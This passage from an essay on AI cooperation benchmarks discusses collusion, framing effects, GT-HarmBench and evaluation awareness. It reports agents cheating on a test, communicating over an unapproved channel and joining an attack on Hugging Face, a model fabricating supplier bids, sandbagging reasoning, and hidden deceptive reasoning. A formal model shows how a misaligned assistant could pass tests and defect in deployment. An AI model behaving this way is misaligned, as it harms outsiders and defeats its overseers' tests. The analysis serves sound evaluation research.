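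Buyers would benefit much more if the broken promise started a price war, so an evaluator can't classify the betrayal without knowing how prices moved over the following days. An agent could have spared both its competitors and its customers by refusing to fix prices, as GPT-5.5 did in the June runs. A score that recorded only whether agents kept their agreements would give no credit for this refusal.

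News reports can also blur the distinction between breaking an agreement and harming people outside it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* lists breaking cooperative agreements with competitors among the model's faults, along with inventing supplier bids and ignoring customers who were owed refunds. Inventing a bid deceives a supplier and ignoring a refund request hurts a customer, but whether breaking an agreement hurts anyone besides the other sellers depends on what they had agreed.

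### Agents that helped each other attack a company

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks when many of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, investigated what the agents did and why. Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

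About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be working separately, shared their work through a channel OpenAI had not approved. They helped each other cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The reason agents gave most often was to learn how the test was scored. Some ended their own runs to get information for the group.

Many cooperation benchmarks would have rewarded this behaviour. These agents shared their findings, unlike some models in Yadav and colleagues' information-sharing game, and did so without being told to cooperate. An agent that ends its own run so that others can learn something also contributes to a public good. At least one agent judged the attack malicious and refused to take part, and a score based only on the group's results would have classed it as a free-rider.

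Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They were mainly trying to do well on their tasks, and some of the resulting harm fell on Hugging Face. Agents can harm an outsider in this way without being hostile to it if they give its interests too little weight.

The incident supports only limited conclusions about cooperation in general. The investigators studied roughly one week of activity, most of it from a single unreleased model, with GPT-5.6 Sol accounting for around 5%. The activity was therefore closer to self-play than to cooperation between strangers, and it is poor evidence that agents from competing companies would organise themselves as readily.

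### Is cooperative skill good in itself?

One view is that researchers should measure how well agents cooperate and leave the uses of that skill to others. Agents that share a goal still break each other's code and leave messages unanswered, and fixing these faults would help the people who rely on those agents. Many tasks, such as two cooks making soup together, have no outsiders to harm. A score that combined skill with ethics could also be harder to interpret, because a low result might come from an agent that couldn't cooperate or from one that refused to join a cartel. On this view, laws and market rules should deal with collusion, as they do when people fix prices.

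The opposing view is that cooperative skill is dual-use. An agent that can build trust, divide work and recover from a misunderstanding can use those abilities in a research team or a cartel. Hammond and colleagues list miscoordination, conflict and collusion as ways groups of agents can go wrong, and reducing miscoordination could make collusion easier. Developers also train models to do well on tests, so if a test rewards sellers for raising their joint profit, training on it could teach them to collude even if nobody intended that.

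The disagreement is partly about whether developers can improve agents' ability to cooperate without making them more likely to misuse it. The evidence so far suggests that the ability and the tendency to misuse it can vary separately. The models in the June vending runs could all send and answer emails, but they differed in whether they proposed, accepted or rejected price-fixing. If the tendency to collude is separate from the ability to cooperate, developers can try to reduce it without making agents worse at cooperating, and they need a test that detects it.

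The case for separate scores is stronger than the case for adding a penalty to a single score, because separate scores keep both skill and harm to outsiders visible. Anthropic already does something similar in a different setting, with an audit of Claude Opus 5 that covers both inappropriate uncooperative behaviour and cooperation with misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports, as a point in the model's favour, that it cooperated with misuse less than any other model tested. However, the audit mainly concerns how a model treats requests, so a good result would not show that the model refuses to fix prices with another agent.

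Leaving collusion to the law is also harder when nobody has made an agreement. Fish and colleagues found that pricing agents raised prices without communicating, even though their owners had asked only for profit. They quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who says a company can't claim to take antitrust compliance seriously if nobody there understands its pricing technology. A test that measures the effect on buyers would at least give such a company results to examine before it deploys an agent.

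### What a score for outsiders would need

The designer first has to decide whose interests count. In a vending machine test, that could include customers, suppliers and any competitors outside the pact. The simulation then has to record how each of them fares, because a final bank balance doesn't show how many customers went without a drink or how much they would have paid for it. Some outsiders, such as Hugging Face, aren't part of the test until an agent reaches them, so the designer also needs to record actions outside the permitted environment.

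Harm also has to be measured against a baseline. A simple measure is

effect on outsiders = their payoff with these agents − their payoff at the baseline

The measured harm to buyers depends on which baseline price the designer chooses. If the baseline for the umbrella shops is a price of 2, charging 3 reduces the buyers' gain from 15.5 to 7, an effect of −8.5. If the baseline is 1, which only covers the shops' costs, the buyers would have gained 25.5, so even charging 2 counts as harm. If the baseline is last year's price and the shops were already charging 3, the cartel appears to do no harm.

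Fish and colleagues' baseline is better than any of these for pricing tests, because it is the price that independent profit-seeking firms would set in a single period. Their two reference points also show how closely collusion can resemble cooperation in a score. On a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit, an evaluator would measure collusion with

(joint profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

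This is the rescaled welfare formula from *CoopEval*, with competitive pricing replacing mutual defection and monopoly pricing replacing full cooperation. The same score could therefore count as a success on one leaderboard and a warning on another.

Outside a simulation, nobody knows the exact demand, so the evaluator has to estimate the baseline. Blocking the agents' messages may not provide one, since agents can keep prices high without communicating. A better comparison would replace one agent with a program that sets the most profitable price for the current period, regardless of what happened earlier.

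The last decision is how much weight to give outsiders. In the umbrella example, the shops gain 4 and the buyers lose 8.5, so the pact looks worthwhile if a loss to buyers counts for less than 47% as much as an equal gain to the shops. With equal weights, this pact shows a net loss, but other pacts that harm buyers may not. If all ten buyers had been willing to pay 4, nobody would have stopped buying, and the shops would have gained the 10 that the buyers lost, leaving the total unchanged. Researchers should therefore publish the outsiders' result separately, so that readers can see how much the group's success harmed them.

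A researcher could test whether an agent takes outsiders into account by offering it two deals with the same partner and the same joint profit. In the vending simulation, two agents might combine their orders to get a bulk discount, or agree on a minimum price. An agent that accepts both deals can cooperate but gives its customers little weight. An agent that accepts the discount and rejects the minimum price can cooperate and shows some restraint. An agent that rejects both may be cautious or may be a poor negotiator, so the researcher should also ask it who would gain and who would lose from each deal.

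## Whether test behaviour predicts behaviour in use

An agent that rejects a price-fixing deal in a vending simulation might still accept one when it runs a real shop. Cecilia Tilli of the Cooperative AI Foundation argues that simulated dilemmas are weak evidence of how agents will behave outside them. She says the scenarios are too simple, models react to how a researcher describes a game, poor strategic ability can look like goodwill, and models may recognise a test. There is strong evidence that framing affects models' behaviour, but little so far that they recognise tests.

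A prisoner's dilemma offers two moves and lists every payoff, whereas an agent in a second-hand market has to decide whom to approach, what to disclose and when to walk away, usually without knowing how its partner fares. A two-move game can't show whether the agent would notice an opportunity to cooperate. Tilli accepts that in a complex scenario it becomes hard to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. The fisheries in GovSim, for example, could have collapsed because the agents were uncooperative or because they reasoned poorly. Simple games don't remove this problem, since GPT-4o cooperated in *CoopEval* partly because it chose at random.

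### The same payoffs in a different story

The early evidence on framing comes from models long out of date. In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, Lorè and Heydari (2023) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 play four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. They set each game in five stories, such as a summit between heads of state, a meeting of two chief executives and a chat between friends, and ran every combination 300 times. In the chat between friends, GPT-4 always cooperated, whatever the payoffs. In the other stories, it mostly defected in the prisoner's dilemma. The story influenced GPT-3.5 more than the game did, but for GPT-4 the game mattered more overall.

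GPT-4's stated reason for treating friends kindly was the value of a long relationship, although the rules of the game gave no reason to expect one. People also cooperate at different rates depending on whether an experimenter presents a game as a Wall Street venture or a community project. A researcher who has measured the rate of cooperation in one scenario therefore can't assume, even if treating a friend better than a rival firm is hardly a defect, that the rate will be the same in another.

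*Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that a story about friends raises cooperation by 31 percentage points compared with a story about business. It recalculates published rates without new runs, and its games and stories closely resemble Lorè and Heydari's, so it may add little independent evidence.

The results of a newer experiment are harder to explain as politeness. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and kept the payoffs the same in every version. They wrote the persona, the short description of who the agent is, as a plain paragraph, a descriptive bullet list or a table. All three described a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff. They also varied the wording of the game and the presentation of past rounds. The table below gives the largest difference in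 cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Wording of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Presentation of past rounds | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with the paragraph and 23.0% with the bullet list. Each condition had only 30 runs, but the low end of the 95% interval for the drop is still 62 percentage points. The players with the bullet list also scored 1.48 points less per round, in a game where steady cooperation gives 3. A researcher who tried only one layout could have reported either 98.2% or 23.0% as the model's cooperation rate. The other two changes had much smaller effects than the layout for GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini, but for DeepSeek the wording of the game had a slightly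 larger effect. The differences in the last row could be due to chance, except for GPT-5.2's.

When the same models played fixed programs such as tit-for-tat, switching GPT-5.2 from the paragraph to the bullet list changed its cooperation by only 27 points on average. Ye and colleagues conclude that interaction between models can amplify the effect of a small change in a prompt. This happened for three of the four models, while DeepSeek reacted slightly less to the change when it played a copy of itself. Part of the amplification may simply come from changing both players' instructions at once, which the researchers did because the two copies had matching personas. Giving the bullet list to only one copy would show how much of the amplification this explains.

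*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), an earlier paper by the same team, proposed that a claim should be no stronger than the checks behind it. A simulation that only suggests a hypothesis needs modest checks, while one that guides policy needs the most extensive ones. By that standard, a market operator who wants to predict how agents will trade should test them with the kinds of prompts her users write.

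### High-stakes stories from simple games

If bare games are too artificial, a researcher can embed them in realistic situations. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HarmBench*, did this on a large scale, starting from a public catalogue of AI risks maintained at MIT:

1. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 read 1,612 risks and picked out 604 that involve several parties whose choices affect each other.
2. It matched each of them to one or more of six two-player games, which gave 1,816 combinations.
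3. It wrote a story for each combination, told from both players' points of view, with hidden numerical payoffs.
4. It rated the stories for realism and for fit with the intended game. The researchers kept the 1,535 that scored at least 8 out of 10 on both.

In one story, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival state faces the same choice. The model reads the minister's side and recommends an action, then separately does the same for the rival's side. The researchers check whether the two recommendations together produce the highest total payoff for the two players.

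Fifteen models reached that outcome in 61% of cases on average. The rate was 80% in pure coordination games, 77% in Chicken, 57% in stag hunts and 47% in prisoner's dilemmas. In Chicken, each player does best by being aggressive while the other plays safe, but if both are aggressive, both get their worst result. More capable models did not consistently do better.

When Cobben and colleagues added the numerical payoffs to the stories, the share of best joint outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken fell by 10.6 points on average. Replacing the stories with numbers alone had a far larger effect in the prisoner's dilemma. The table shows how often selected models reached the best joint outcome.

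| Model | Prisoner's dilemma, story | Prisoner's dilemma, numbers only | Chicken, story | Chicken, numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 0% | 92% | 94% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 8% | 87% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 29% | 88% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 0% | 90% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 0% | 91% | 94% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 0% | 91% | 93% |

Without a story, these models defected where defection was the dominant action and mostly played safe where mutual aggression would be a disaster. The numbers-only version therefore shows mainly that they understand the games. The stories give them reasons to cooperate that are not in the payoffs.

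Those reasons may have little to do with the other player. In another story, the security chiefs of two payment companies discover that someone has altered their shared ledger, and each must either report the breach, which counts as cooperation, or keep quiet. A model might recommend reporting because hiding a breach is dishonest and probably illegal, whatever the effect on the rival company. To separate honesty from concern for the rival, a researcher could write a version in which both companies gain by keeping quiet and only their customers lose. If a model still recommends reporting, its choice reflects honesty, and its high score in the original story is weaker evidence of cooperation.

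### Does realistic wording make a test realistic?

The evidence that these stories are realistic comes mostly from GPT-5.1, which both wrote and rated them. The researchers also checked quality informally, and two people classified 30 of the stories by game and gave the same answer for 26. This agreement shows that readers can usually recognise the intended game, but not that people or agents face such decisions in this form. The stories come from 604 risks and share one template, so they represent far fewer than 1,535 independent situations.

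Each story spells out all four outcomes and how the speaker feels about them. A real security chief would have to work these out, and might miss the option that helps both companies. The models also only give advice, so they don't carry out the decision, hear from the other side or respond to a partner's reaction. Cobben and colleagues list this advisory role as one of the limits of their benchmark.

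Their results are stable when they repeat the same test. They reran 13 models five times on 278 stories, and on average 92% of the answers matched the most common result for that story. But a test can be consistently wrong, like a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high. Repeating a test shows how much its results vary by chance. We need different tests, or records from use, to learn whether it measures the right thing.

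Two tests can rank the same models in opposite order. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%. In the prisoner's dilemma stories, two copies of GPT-5 Nano both cooperated 49% of the time, and two copies of Gemini 3 Pro did so 9% of the time. The studies differ in the number of rounds, the partners and the way they count cooperation, so neither result refutes the other. But a buyer looking for the more cooperative model would choose differently depending on which study she had read.

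The ranking of rules that support cooperation also changes between benchmarks. Contracts did best in *CoopEval*, where players wrote them and a program enforced them. *GT-HarmBench* only described such rules in the prompt. A sentence telling the model about a signed contract raised the share of best joint outcomes by only 3 points, compared with 31 for a sentence in which a mediator recommends an action. In Chicken, the contract and message prompts increased crashes, because models told that the other party would swerve often drove straight on.

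The order of the options can also affect scores. In games where two players only need to pick the same option, copies of a model often succeed by choosing whichever comes first in the list. When Cobben and colleagues shuffled the lists, success fell by an average of 10.5 percentage points. GPT-4o dropped from 69% to 52%, about the 50% expected from two players choosing between two options at random. Agents from different companies are unlikely to receive their options in the same order, so the score from unshuffled lists would overstate how well they coordinate.

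### Games that a model already knows

A model trained on thousands of pages about the prisoner's dilemma may repeat the textbook answer. Lorè and Heydari found a sign of this in 2023, when GPT-4 often described other games as versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Newer models are better at telling games apart. When Cobben and colleagues asked models to classify the games in their study, the best, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time.

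Recognising a game doesn't determine how a model plays it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified 91% of the games correctly and reached mutual cooperation in 75% of the prisoner's dilemma stories, compared with 18% for Gemini 3 Flash.

Testing models with unfamiliar payoffs is a more direct check. Kundu and colleagues, who told models how similar they were to their partners, repeated their prisoner's dilemma with 3 or 7 extra points for each player whose partner cooperated, and again with a ranking of the outcomes instead of points. The overall pattern held in both versions, although the models cooperated much less at intermediate similarity scores when given rankings. Cooperation also fell when the researchers replaced "similar" with "different" and reversed the scores to keep the information the same.

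This shows that the original result did not depend on one famous set of payoffs, but it does not show that the models used the payoffs in their reasoning. The bonus leaves the gain from defecting at 1 point and makes a similar partner's cooperation worth more, so a player who reasoned from similarity should have started to cooperate at lower scores. If the models hardly adjusted, they may have recognised the type of game and responded without calculating from the payoffs.

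A better test would keep the prisoners' story but change the payoffs so that cooperating is better whatever the other player does. A model that still defects is probably repeating a memorised answer. The opposite test would present a true prisoner's dilemma as an unfamiliar task, such as two agents deciding whether to clean up a shared database, and check whether the model makes the same choice as in the famous version.

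### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Tilli cites a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, whose title states its finding. Evaluation awareness matters for a benchmark only if it changes what the model does.

Suspecting a test can change a model's behaviour for the better. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) reprints the reasoning of Claude 3.7, an older Anthropic model, during a biology test. The model had read that a high score would prevent its release, so it planned to give some wrong answers. It then decided that the real test was probably of its ethics and answered correctly, so an evaluator who saw only the answers would have recorded honest behaviour.

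The best figure for games comes from *GT-HarmBench*, in which another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read 2,666 samples of reasoning from ten models and looked for cases where a model recognised a test and changed its behaviour to pass. It flagged nine samples (0.34%), and no model exceeded 2%. This suggests that models rarely do this openly, but they could still recognise a test without writing it down. For half of the models, the judge saw only summaries of the reasoning. Kovařík and colleagues also describe a case in which OpenAI's o3 was penalised for deceptive reasoning and learned to hide the signs while keeping the behaviour.

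Researchers could test whether awareness of being tested matters, without relying on what models write, by giving a model the same story with a note that it comes from a benchmark, a note that it comes from a paying client, or no note. If the model cooperates equally often in all three cases, awareness matters little for that story. If it cooperates more with the benchmark note, its ordinary score may overstate how much it cooperates in use.

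### Behaving well in order to be released

Even a system without feelings or a hidden plan can treat a test differently from real use. Kovařík and colleagues cite the Volkswagen cars whose software detected an emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode. They argue that an AI system pursuing a goal of its own has a reason to behave well in a test if good behaviour leads to its release.

They illustrate this with a coding assistant that may be misaligned, meaning that it would prefer to write insecure code once in use. Before testing, the odds of this are even. The company runs 1,000 tests, which would catch any defection, and releases the assistant for 10,000 jobs only if it finds none.

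A misaligned assistant that can recognise tests will comply in all 1,000 and may then defect at any rate in use, so the company learns nothing from its clean record. It would be careless to assume instead that a misaligned assistant defects on 1% of all tasks, whatever the circumstances. Under that assumption, its chance of passing every test would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, and a clean record would reduce the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000.

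Now suppose the tests look exactly like real jobs. The assistant has to choose one probability of defecting, p, for both. If it values each defection in use at 1 and everything else at 0, it maximises

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000p

The first factor is the assistant's chance of passing, and the second is the number of defections it can then expect. The assistant's best choice is p = 1/1001, which lets it pass 37% of the time and then defect about ten times in 10,000 jobs. If the assistant was as likely to be aligned as misaligned before the test, there is still a 27% chance that it is misaligned after it passes. But realistic tests have caught most misaligned assistants and made the rest defect rarely.

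The result also depends on the assistant's other goals. If it values a compliant job even a thousandth as much as a defection, the same calculation shows that its best strategy is never to defect. The test would then predict its behaviour correctly, even though the company would be wrong about its motives.

Small clues can undo this. Suppose 1% of real jobs contain something that no test could include, such as a payment that clears at an actual bank. If the assistant defects only when it sees such a sign, it can defect about 100 times in real jobs and never in a test, so even a million tests would not catch it. If tests contain the giveaway signs instead, the assistant may treat their absence as a hint that a job is real. It then risks defecting in a test that has no sign, and running more tests can help to catch it.

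The same reasoning applies to cooperation. For an agent that cares only about later gains, a test resembles the early rounds of a repeated game in which the reward for cooperating is release, so cooperation in the test could reflect patience as easily as goodwill.

Kovařík and colleagues present these models as illustrations and warn readers not to confuse results about a model with results about reality. In 2025 they described AI systems' scores on situational awareness tests as not particularly impressive. There is little direct evidence that language models cooperate in games so that they will be released. Still, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 most often said they were trying to learn how their test was scored, so some systems do direct effort at the test itself.

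### Measuring one property at a time

Tilli proposes that researchers judge agents by measuring separate properties instead of using whole dilemmas. Researchers would need to study how each property affects the results when agents interact, and separately measure how much of it a given agent has. Her list of properties has five clusters, drawn from a 2025 workshop.

| Cluster | A question from the cluster |
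|---|---|
| Fundamental motivational drivers | Will the agent help others at a cost to itself? |
| Modelling itself and others | Can it judge who is trustworthy? |
| Communication and commitments | Does it keep a commitment when this is costly? |
| Normative intelligence and behaviour | Does it recognise and follow social norms? |
| Strategic intelligence and behaviour | Does it look for changes that leave everyone better off? |

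To test whether an agent keeps commitments that cost it money, a researcher could have it promise a bicycle to a buyer for $60, then send a second buyer who offers $70 or $100. In a comparison group, the agent quotes the first buyer $60 but promises nothing. Suppose that when the second buyer offers $70, the agent sells to the first buyer in 90% of runs with a promise and 30% without one. The promise then raises the rate by 60 percentage points. If the rates with the $100 offer are 25% and 5%, the promise raises the rate by only 20 points, so it has much less effect when the agent would earn more by breaking it.

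After the test, the researcher asks the agent what it had promised and what it stood to gain. An agent that has forgotten the promise needs a better memory, while one that remembers it and still sells to the higher bidder has shown a tendency to break its word. The researcher repeats the test with other commitments, such as a delivery date or a code review, and with several prompt layouts.

Such a test is easier to interpret than a survival rate in GovSim. It also doesn't rely on a famous game, and Tilli expects at least some of these tasks to be harder to recognise as tests. But it is still a simulation, and its results may depend on the wording. Changing the layout of a persona moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75 points, and the model's promises may be no more stable.

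Knowing the properties separately may also not be enough to predict what happens when agents meet. If a trade takes place only when the buyer trusts the seller and the seller keeps its word, the share of successful trades is

chance that the buyer trusts × chance that the seller delivers

Raising the seller's reliability from 50% to 90% adds 36 points if buyers trust it 90% of the time, but only 4 points if they trust it 10% of the time. Reliability can also do harm. GPT-5.6 Sol broke its promise to a cartel to keep drink prices at $2.15, and a more trustworthy agent would have been more likely to keep it. Tilli does not claim that the properties on her list are desirable in themselves, because whether they are desirable depends on an agent's other properties and on where people use it.

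Tilli acknowledges that the list may leave out something important. Several agents in Yadav and colleagues' information-sharing game seemed to lose track of their own work when requests piled up. The ability to handle many messages isn't on the list, although it can determine whether a willing agent is useful to its partners. Researchers could look for such gaps by measuring the listed properties in a set of agents, predicting how groups of them will do in a new task, and studying the groups that do much better or worse than predicted. Tilli favours using simulations to check such predictions.

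The main alternative is to generate many more scenarios. Chan, Riché and Clifton worked towards this in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023), and *GT-HarmBench* shows how easily a newer model can produce them. Generated scenarios cover more situations than a researcher could write by hand, but each one changes many things at once, so researchers can't tell from a low average which property is missing. The two approaches combine fairly well. A model could write hundreds of versions of the bicycle promise that differ only in the goods, the setting or the size of the temptation, and people could check a sample for realism.

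### Records from real use

Neither approach can show on its own that a test predicts what happens after release. To show this, researchers need to score several agents in a test, follow the same agents in use, and see whether those that scored higher also treat partners better. In a second-hand market, for example, the operator could record whether agents disclosed known faults, honoured agreed prices and paid refunds. It could also record the users' instructions and the results for both sides.

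These records would be hard to interpret if users chose their own agents. Aggressive sellers might prefer a particular model and tell it to bargain ruthlessly, which would make the model look less cooperative than it is. Assigning models to willing users at random would solve most of this problem. Anthropic's market for employees' belongings came close to such a trial, because its parallel runs gave some people a weaker model.

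Serious breaches may also be too rare to show up in a small trial. If an agent breaks its word with probability p in each deal, the chance of seeing no breach in n deals is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Seeing no breach in 186 deals, the number in Anthropic's main run, would still be compatible with a breach in about one deal in 60. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 deals without a breach.

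Researchers could also use field records to check for evaluation awareness. They could give an agent the same messages it received in real deals, this time in a test environment, and compare its choices. Running each case several times would show how much the agent's answers vary between identical runs. If the agent discloses a cracked frame more often in the replay than it did in the market, the test is making it look more honest than it is.
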